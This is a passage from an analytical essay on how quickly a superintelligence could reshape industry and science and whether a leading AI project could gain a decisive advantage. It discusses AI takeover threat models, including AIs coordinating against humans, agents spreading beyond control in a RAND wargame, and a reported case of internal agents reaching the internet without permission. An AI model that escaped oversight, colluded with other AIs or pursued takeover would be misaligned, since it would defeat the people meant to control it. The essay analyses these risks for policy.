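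Official procedures also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Greater intelligence would not shorten the notice period, but a government could do so quickly by changing the rule.

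Automation can keep a laboratory working through the night, but people may still have to check what it has made. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, ran for 17 days, and its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted. Other chemists argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that none of the materials was new.

### Amodei's compressed century

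The best-known attempt to put these limits together comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked at what point more intelligence would stop helping. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei guessed at five things that could play the part of the planes:

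- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people all take time to respond.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only three days to a forecast.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back technology that works, as Amodei thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
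- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects all but the last of these to loosen over time. An AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal study, or help a government redesign its trial system. So progress would be slow at first and faster later.

Amodei observes that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some also came late. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them in parallel. Amodei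 guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent some of those 25 years waiting for data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself names. They worked out what the system was for by comparing the genes of many bacteria and viruses, and in the 1980s they had sequenced very few.

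He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent if the main limit on progress is how long experiments take. However many laboratories take part, they can run only a few rounds of experiments in one year, but in ten years they can run many rounds on thousands of problems at once. His argument therefore implies much less progress in a superintelligence's first year than the headline figure suggests.

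Clinical trials might shrink more than one would expect. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A standard rule of thumb gives the number needed in each half of a trial:

**n ≈ 16 / d²**

Here d is the average benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. A drug with d = 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each half of the trial, and one with d = 1 needs 16. Amodei thinks an excellent drug could go from start to finish in about a year. He also thinks regulators could have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months rather than the nine he counts.

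But a trial of 16 patients would probably miss a side effect that affects one in a thousand, and it would have to run for five years to detect harm that takes that long to develop. Amodei accepts a version of this point. He thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within the decade, but that people might not know it by then.

### What Amodei has changed since

The 5 to 10 years in the 2024 essay begin when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was still a year or two away, provided that more computing power kept producing more capable AI. By September, he left out that condition when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years".

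In a November video quoted in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), Amodei went further, predicting that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable in Less Than 10 Years* (2026) reports that the video was for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and notes that the 2024 essay had different goals for each of the four diseases.

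In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected results in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, or 2031 to 2036, and his 2026 claim about "the next 5–10 years" covers the same period. But he promised more in 2026. In 2024 he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Since Anthropic had shares to sell when he made the stronger claim, the essay is a better guide to what he can defend.

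He has also become more worried about AI that builds better AI. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he predicted that this would have less effect than people might imagine, because other factors would limit progress. By September 2026, it was one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, because it had already started and could outpace people's ability to control AI. The two positions are compatible, since software could improve dangerously fast while a drug trial still took a year.

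### Could it skip the factories?

In the fastest scenarios, the AI bypasses ordinary factories by using molecular machines that build copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of such machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out many of the designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his scheme, tiny devices would position reactive molecules precisely and join them, much as a factory robot joins parts.

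Small machines can multiply much faster than large ones. Suppose one weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and can copy itself in an hour, like some of the molecular factories in the Sable story. A tonne of them is a billion billion machines. Starting from one machine, reaching that number takes 60 doublings, or two and a half days.

Living cells are the best evidence that something like this is possible. Every cell contains molecular machines called ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following genetic instructions, and some bacteria can double in number in 20 minutes. Yudkowsky's proposed shortcut starts with proteins, which commercial laboratories already make to order. Since he suggested it, AI has become much better at the first step, predicting the shapes of proteins. Amodei mentions that AlphaFold does this far better than decades of careful physical modelling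 did.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought Drexler's machines could not work. He argued that their arms, being made of atoms themselves, would be too bulky to control everything around a reaction, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials an engineer would want. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

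If Smalley was right about water, self-copying machines might still be possible, but they would resemble new kinds of microbe more than tiny factories. They could be very dangerous even if they couldn't build a computer chip.

Critics in online forums have concentrated on the timetable. They expect even a superintelligence to need many rounds of laboratory work, because an exact simulation of thousands of interacting atoms takes an enormous amount of computation and faster approximations introduce errors. With the 72-hour turnaround in Yudkowsky's scenario, 30 rounds would take three months. Defenders answer that a superintelligence could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, and so need only a few rounds.

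Materials and energy would also limit growth. Bacteria that kept doubling every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth within two days, but they run out of food long before that. Molecular manufacturing is too plausible to rule out. But to have it within a week of activation, an AI would also need to get a new kind of machine almost right the first time, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

### Robots that build robots

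Larger machines are easier to reason about because factories and robots already exist. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe an economy in which machines take over physical as well as mental work. They expect this industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. They divide it into three stages, the last of which is molecular manufacturing.

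In the first stage, AI directs human workers. An AI might watch through a mechanic's glasses, for instance, and explain how to fix an unfamiliar engine. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output from three sources:

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2-fold |
| Better-run organisations | About 3-fold |
| More manual workers | About 2-fold |

Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down to 10. They think output could grow tenfold within a few years. If that took three years, output would grow about 2.15-fold a year.

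The factor for better workers relies on a guess that the best manual workers are 2 to 6 times as productive as the average. According to a reader of *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim objected that a few workers may be many times better than that, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because some of the difference between workers comes from physical skill gained through practice, which instructions can't provide at once, and because ten times the output needs far more steel, electricity and machinery.

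In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar argue that such a system could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology and fully automated mental work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure using input–output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. One can use these tables to estimate how much of its own output an economy would need to build a copy of itself if it no longer needed workers. If $100 worth of factories and robots can produce another $100 worth in a year, after covering materials and repairs, the total doubles in a year.

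The guest in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* defends the annual figure even under heavy regulation, and argues that raw material shortages wouldn't be a hard barrier. It is encouraging that two methods agree, but both assume AI can already do every physical job. An input–output table alone also doesn't show how long a new factory takes to build, so the first copies could arrive late.

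Even a one-year doubling time would feel slow at first:

| Time since the start | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| One week | 1.3% higher |
| One month | 6% higher |
| One year | Twice as high |
| Ten years | 1,024 times as high |

The first year therefore depends mostly on existing factories and people. If a superintelligence starts with a million capable robots, and they build enough new ones to double their number every year, they would add a million in the first year and reach a billion after ten. If existing factories with human staff also made a million robots a month during the first year, the rate that factories in *AI 2027* eventually reach, they would add another 12 million. The second year would then start with 14 million robots instead of two million, and the total would reach a billion about seven years after the start.

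Someone has to own those factories or persuade their owners to convert them. A superintelligence could grow much faster in its first year if it appeared in a country with a large car industry than in a country without one.

Later doublings might come faster as AI improves the designs. If each took 20% less time than the last, ten doublings would take about four and a half years instead of ten years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Weekly doubling couldn't last long, since it would multiply physical labour 67 million times in half a year. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the natural resources that would eventually limit growth and argues that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in industry than in software. One reason to agree is that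 industry can grow by building more of the same robots, whereas better software needs new ideas.

Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on speed. A commenter on LessWrong thought biology should give a lower limit instead, because evolution needn't have produced the fastest possible design, just as machines can go faster than a cheetah. The logic seems right, but a bacterium copies itself from fairly simple ingredients, while a robot needs motors and chips from some of the most complicated factories in the world.

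### Do organisations set the pace?

Calculations like these leave out the delays caused by hospital boards, planning committees and managers who prefer the old system. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs much faster, but testing them still takes years because of regulation and patient safety.

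In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples shows why slow adoption can be right. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

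A better AI would make fewer such mistakes, but the hospital would still need evidence of that. Organisations may also have to change before they get much use from a new tool. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because the big gains came from rearranging the building around them.

Kapoor and colleagues call the opposite view "technological determinism" and use Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example. That is a little unfair, because Amodei counts slow institutions among the limits on progress. He and Kapoor's group actually disagree about how quickly those limits would be overcome. Kapoor and colleagues also want to overcome them, and propose research into faster drug testing, including tests by computer simulation.

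A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of Amodei's bottlenecks. For example, a superintelligence could help start a new company instead of reforming a slow one, or find a country willing to host its trials. In *AI 2027*, governments open special zones where the usual rules don't apply. The guest on Forethought's podcast says restraint would be unstable, since a country that chose slow growth would fall behind its competitors.

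These replies are convincing for organisations that face competition. A software company that ignored a much better rival would soon lose its customers. The replies are weaker for courts, regulators and electricity networks, which nobody can easily bypass, and for choices that depend on trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Under those conditions, people might decide hastily or refuse to decide.

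A hostile AI wouldn't wait for permits, but other things would slow it down. It couldn't openly order a thousand factories, and any cells it cultured would grow no faster than anyone else's. The argument about organisations is therefore mainly about how quickly people would get the benefits of AI, and is much less a reason to feel safe.

### What AI has done to the economy so far

The evidence from 2026 fits the view that organisations set the pace, at least for AI short of superintelligence. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that businesses were adopting AI rapidly, but that most still used it lightly or not at all. They also found that its effects on employment and productivity were small. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the autumn's advances.

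Spending on AI is much easier to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in US data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Yet he estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. This is mostly because investment is only 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and about 1% of GDP went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. Counting the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices, he puts the total effect at about 0.6%.

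Furman used a Federal Reserve model of the economy that he considers plausible but not definitive. His estimate covers the effect of building for AI, but not the effects of using it. He sees signs of a productivity gain, but calls them "debatable and not large". An AI can therefore prove famous theorems for some time before its effects are visible in the national accounts.

The boom may have left the United States less ready for an industrial explosion. Over the past year, spending on building factories fell by 22% after adjusting for costs. High interest rates are one possible cause, since Furman expects them to hold back other kinds of investment when an economy is near full employment. If the first year depends on existing factories, building fewer now would leave the country with less capacity to start from.

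Data centres face physical limits even when money is plentiful. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a site drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. He projects 183 gigawatts of new American capacity by 2032, in a building programme larger, relative to the economy, than the railways were. Even so, he considers power, transmission lines and suitable land as important to AI's growth as better models and chips. A superintelligence would want more data centres almost at once, but it would have to wait for all three.

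### A week, a year and a decade

The estimates below are rough and assume that the superintelligence has its owner's support. The robot row counts time from when AI can do all physical work, which may be well after activation.

| What sets the pace | First week | First year | First decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Plans, designs and software | Fast change in software companies, little in hospitals or building | Some industries transformed, others still adapting |
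| Experiments, as in Amodei's essay | Thousands of experiments designed, early results from cell cultures | Several major discoveries, perhaps a first excellent drug through its trials | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology |
| Robots that copy themselves yearly | About 1% more robots | One doubling, plus whatever existing factories add | A thousandfold increase, or more if doublings get shorter |
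| Molecular manufacturing | Tonnes of machines, but only if a working design exists at the start | Growth until materials or energy run short | Limits set by physics and by whoever controls the machines |

Several of these could happen together. For example, the number of robots could be doubling every year in one country while hospitals in another were still deciding whether to trust an AI's diagnosis. Molecular manufacturing is the only one that would remake much of the physical world in the first week, and the only one that depends on a machine nobody has built. In the other three, the most important physical events of that week would be orders for parts, laboratory time, land and electricity, and most of the deliveries would come months later.

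## Would the first system stay ahead, and would others have time to respond?

If most of a superintelligence's physical projects take months, its owner's rivals and governments have months to react. That time would help them little if the owner were already too far ahead to stop. Nick Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technology and other resources to take complete control of the world.

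### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. In the big technology races of the twentieth century, that gap was usually a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting days would therefore almost certainly finish before the second project began its own. A takeoff lasting months could finish before or after that point, and one lasting decades would give many projects time to catch up.

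In his example of the middle case, one project reaches human-level AI six months before its rival. The leader then takes nine months to reach crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. At that point the rival is still only six months behind, but it is three months short of crossover, so its AI still depends mostly on people to improve it.

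A leader might not use such an advantage. The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, and it didn't conquer the world, though it had only a handful of bombs in the first years of its monopoly and might not have been able to. Bostrom thought human leaders hold back because they can't be sure of winning, face opposition at home and have moral objections. He thought an AI might have fewer such reasons.

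*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning an AI race doesn't guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. A winner also needs a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI will lead to profit or success in war.

### How three months become thirty

Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times faster. The rival keeps working at the old pace until it reaches the point where the leader sped up, which takes three months. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gap after t months is:

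**gap = 3 + (10 − 1) × t, for the first three months**

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but at ten times the earlier pace, the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress in that time. That is roughly the difference between the first ChatGPT and the Claude 4 models of May 2025. If the rival then speeds up tenfold as well, the gap stays at thirty months of progress for as long as both keep up that pace.

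The gap would close again if software progress hit a limit. If the easy gains run out after five years' worth of progress, the leader would use them up in six months and the rival would catch up three months later. The leader would then have about nine months from when it sped up to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. That might be enough time to break into a great many computers, but it is little time to build factories.

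In September 2026 Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a dozen other researchers warned that an intelligence explosion could make modest leads decisive in this way. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of their paper, reports their fear that a decisive lead could severely weaken checks and balances between states, between companies and within governments. They add that even the prospect of such a lead could start an international conflict.

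In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was about to gain control of superintelligence. They propose making this threat explicit as a deterrent. A three-month lead would then be much less safe than the table suggests. But the threat works only if the state making it finds out about its rival's progress in time, and it could be most dangerous when a government merely suspects that it is losing.

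### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Whether a lead lasts also depends on how much of the leader's progress leaks out. This was the main question in the 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Hanson thought very rapid growth was possible. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years after they took up farming and every 15 years after industry began. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. But he expected the growth to spread through the whole economy. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal, but other countries copied its machines and caught up.

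To show why he doubted a local explosion, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it expects to take over much of the world economy. He thought investors should be sceptical, since companies get most of their tools from other companies and can't keep good ideas to themselves for long. His real example was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. It invented the computer mouse, but others took up its ideas and it never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

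Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the engineers' brains as they were. He argued that an AI that improved its own thinking could use that better thinking to improve itself further, which no company had ever done. He also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble using one another's knowledge, so one project could get far ahead without trading with anyone. Hanson thought developers would have strong commercial reasons to make their systems compatible, and that those who shared most would beat those who worked alone.

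### Who was right about leaks?

So far, much of what AI developers know has spread to their competitors. The leading language models all build on a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they learn from much of the same text. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

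Developers can also copy a rival's model without seeing its weights, by training their own on its answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. This is close to the sharing of knowledge between AIs that Yudkowsky thought would be difficult, although Hanson expected the sharing to be voluntary.

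Rivals can copy a model most easily when the public can use it. Anthropic's staff were using a Mythos-class model 105 days before one went on general release. If open-weight models reach the same level three months after a release, they are about six and a half months behind the leader's internal models. If AI progress became ten times faster, a gap of that length would equal 65 months of progress at the old pace. A company that stopped releasing its best models would also prevent rivals from learning from those models' answers.

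Theft could still close the gap at once, as it nearly does when China steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to help protect both model weights and the techniques behind them in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. But a thief would get the model only as it was on the day of the theft, and would need a lot of chips to benefit as much as its owner.

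The uneven distribution of chips is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. When AI does the research, the company with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. But the companies that supply the chips sell to several competitors at once. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, so the leader's rivals would probably get a better chip soon after the leader did.

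Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. Tom Davidson and his co-authors expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, because nobody else has to take part. An explosion that includes chip factories would involve many industries and countries. Yudkowsky's picture therefore fits the first months better and Hanson's fits the later years better, unless the leader already has a decisive advantage by then.

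### Is a single leader necessary?

All of this assumes the danger comes from one project getting ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could overpower humanity even if no project had a decisive lead. He argued that AIs about as capable as humans could do it if they became very numerous and worked together against us.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. By one estimate, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year, which would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

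The figure now looks high. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that Chan and his co-authors expect one developer to be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Even a few million experts who never slept would be a formidable opponent, but they would be heavily outnumbered and would depend on power stations run by others.

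Karnofsky also answered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no one system could take over. He wrote that this balance of power helps only if the AIs stay on different sides. If they would all rather work with one another than with people, the relevant comparison is between the combined strength of all the AIs and that of all humans.

He assumed that the AIs would coordinate and asked what would happen next, so his argument doesn't show that they would. Copies of one model might coordinate easily because they have the same goals. Models from rival companies would have to trust each other first, and one of them might gain more by reporting the plot. But his argument weakens the hope that copying and leaks make the world safe, because the leaks Hanson describes would stop one company from dominating the others while giving every company a large population of AIs.

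### Why outsiders might not know

Others can't respond to a system they don't know about. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it, and a company with a superintelligence would have much stronger reasons to keep it secret, because publicity would attract spies, regulators and perhaps saboteurs.

Even a breach can stay secret from the public for more than a year. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about the company's technology. Executives told staff in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it.

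Governments also depend on the companies to learn what the models can do. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal notes that the leading laboratories hold most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses.

The early signs of an intelligence explosion might be ambiguous even to people who could see them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the automation of AI research. Leading companies already rely on AI throughout their research. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see researchers using better tools. In the first weeks of a real explosion, both groups could look at the same rising test scores and still disagree.

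False alarms would make the first sign of a hostile superintelligence harder to spot, because people would have to pick it out from many other incidents. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused any harm. In the worst known case, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

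Employees are the most likely source of a warning, as in *AI 2027*, where a leaked memo reaches the press about a month after Agent-4 arrives. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A statement like this can alert governments to a general danger, but not to the moment when a particular system reaches a dangerous level of capability.

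### What Chan, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors propose

The September paper is partly an attempt to address this ignorance before it matters. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity, so their companies haven't promised to do anything it proposes.

They don't regard an explosion as certain. Olson lists several things they think could prevent one, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, work that is hard to automate and long training runs. But if these don't hold it back, they write, "the window for action may close" once it begins. Their proposals fall into three groups, which GovAI summarises:

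- **Seeing what is happening.** Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is improving, where they spend their research money and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.
- **Steering and limiting it.** Governments would set safety requirements, and perhaps a speed limit on the growth of AI abilities. They would monitor high-stakes experiments and be able to shut them down, and research would take place on secure, isolated networks. Countries would share reports of incidents, prepare agreements to slow down together and make clear how deterrence would apply.
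- **Preparing everyone else.** Governments would write emergency plans for cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would also make sure that AI follows the law, and give citizens and other branches of government the means to detect and challenge its misuse.

The first group is the most urgent because the others depend on it. A speed limit is useless if nobody outside the company can measure the speed. The first group is also the easiest to start, since one country could place auditors in its own companies without waiting for a treaty. But reporting would have to be frequent. If a company's research became ten times faster and it reported every quarter, it could make thirty months' worth of progress between reports.

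Speed limits are much harder. A country that imposed one alone would give its rivals time to catch up, and a country that agreed to one with China would need a way to check that China was complying. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the technical tools for this don't exist yet.

### Keeping the options open

RAND, an American research organisation that has advised the US government since the early nuclear age, starts from the view that nobody knows enough to choose one plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its September 2026 paper on strategy, which recommends "Freedom of Action". The United States would spend money now so that it could still choose between very different policies later. RAND sorts those into seven types:

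| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, sharing chips and control |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally and get ready to absorb accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds that each side can verify |
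| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development to make AI safe |

The right choice depends on five things RAND considers unknown. One is whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is, and the United States could keep it, acting alone might make sense. If AI spreads too easily, no country could use it to dictate terms to the rest. The other four unknowns are how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether one country can suppress another's programme.

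RAND wants the United States to keep its options open by investing in AI safety, ways to monitor AI and computing power at home and abroad, modernised security agencies and emergency plans. The best argument for these investments is that most of them would be useful under several of the seven strategies. Clark thinks the country is following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

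The drawback of waiting is that some options disappear sooner than others. A moratorium is easiest to agree on before anyone is far ahead, since a leader with a thirty-month advantage would have little reason to sign. In the example above, a decisive advantage could go from impossible to real in three months, so a government that waited for proof might no longer have that option when the proof came.

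Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is less ambitious. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whichever way the race goes. It does not propose trying to win the race or slow it.

### A crisis in two hours

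RAND has also tested how officials might react. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same simulated crisis four times in 2025, with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts. Each group spent two hours playing the senior committee that advises the president on national security.

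In the game, the crisis begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee meets again and learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

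The participants' biggest problem in the first meeting was that the possible culprits called for opposite responses. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to ready forces around Taiwan. If an AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, but some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as better defending power systems and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

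Every group also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but doubted the government could do it. Nobody had a list of the machines and their locations, and private companies, some of them foreign, would have to cooperate. One group realised it might have no trustworthy way to call anyone, because the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks. Two groups discussed what the public should do, but couldn't agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots themselves.

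By the second meeting, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted backup systems, a quick way to analyse hostile AI, a channel to China and a detailed plan, all of which would have had to be in place before the attack.

Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario to expose such gaps, so it can't show how likely the crisis is. The scenario is unusually bad, since the AI has already spread everywhere by the second meeting. But the committee's job is made easier because the attack is obvious from the start and the committee gets a firm answer about who did it.

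RAND has since used the format for other crises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on a series of exercises about AI and dangerous viruses. They suggest better early warning of outbreaks and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. In *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, Sytsma (2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption.

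### The committee's clock and the AI's

RAND chose the week-long gap between the two meetings, but real investigations have often taken longer. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures after 25 days. It took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, a program that disabled computers around the world in 2017. Officials may have known sooner, but allies and the public had to wait for the announcements.

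| Story | Time until the turning point | Left after a week | Left after 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's hard takeoff | Perhaps less than 100 hours | None | None |
| Gwern's week | About a week, until the successor matches the best human minds | Almost none | None |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About three months, until people lose any plausible chance of control | Nearly three months | About two months |
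| Sable | More than five months, until the pandemic | Over four months | Over four months |

In the two fastest stories, the contest would end while the committee was still arguing about China. Only measures already in place, or that one person could order in minutes, would make any difference. The two slower stories would leave time for several meetings, but neither starts with an attack that would make anyone call one. Agent-4 looks like a successful product with a worrying memo about it, and Sable looks like good software.

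Agreement between governments would take even longer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two countries then set up a direct line, which started working ten months after the crisis. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China sign their treaty about ten months after Agent-4 arrives, when superintelligence has existed for three months.

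Governments can act quickly once they know what they are dealing with. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release, which was less time than RAND's committee took to get its answer. But by then, Anthropic's staff had been using a model of that class for more than three months.

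## Can anyone predict what a smarter mind will do?

Auditors, deterrents and emergency plans are useful only if people can foresee something about how a superintelligence would behave. The event-horizon thesis casts doubt on whether they can. It is named after the boundary around a black hole, which nobody outside can see past because light cannot escape. The weak form of the thesis holds that the future becomes harder to predict once smarter-than-human minds exist, while the strong form holds that nobody can predict anything after that point.

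If the weak form is right, forecasts about superintelligence need wider margins of error. The strong form would make them all worthless, whether they predict a catastrophe within days or, more reassuringly, decades of gradual change.

### The story Vinge couldn't write

Vernor Vinge ran into this problem while writing fiction. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence, and the obvious sequel was about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is brilliant, but can't give the character plans that the author is unable to think of.

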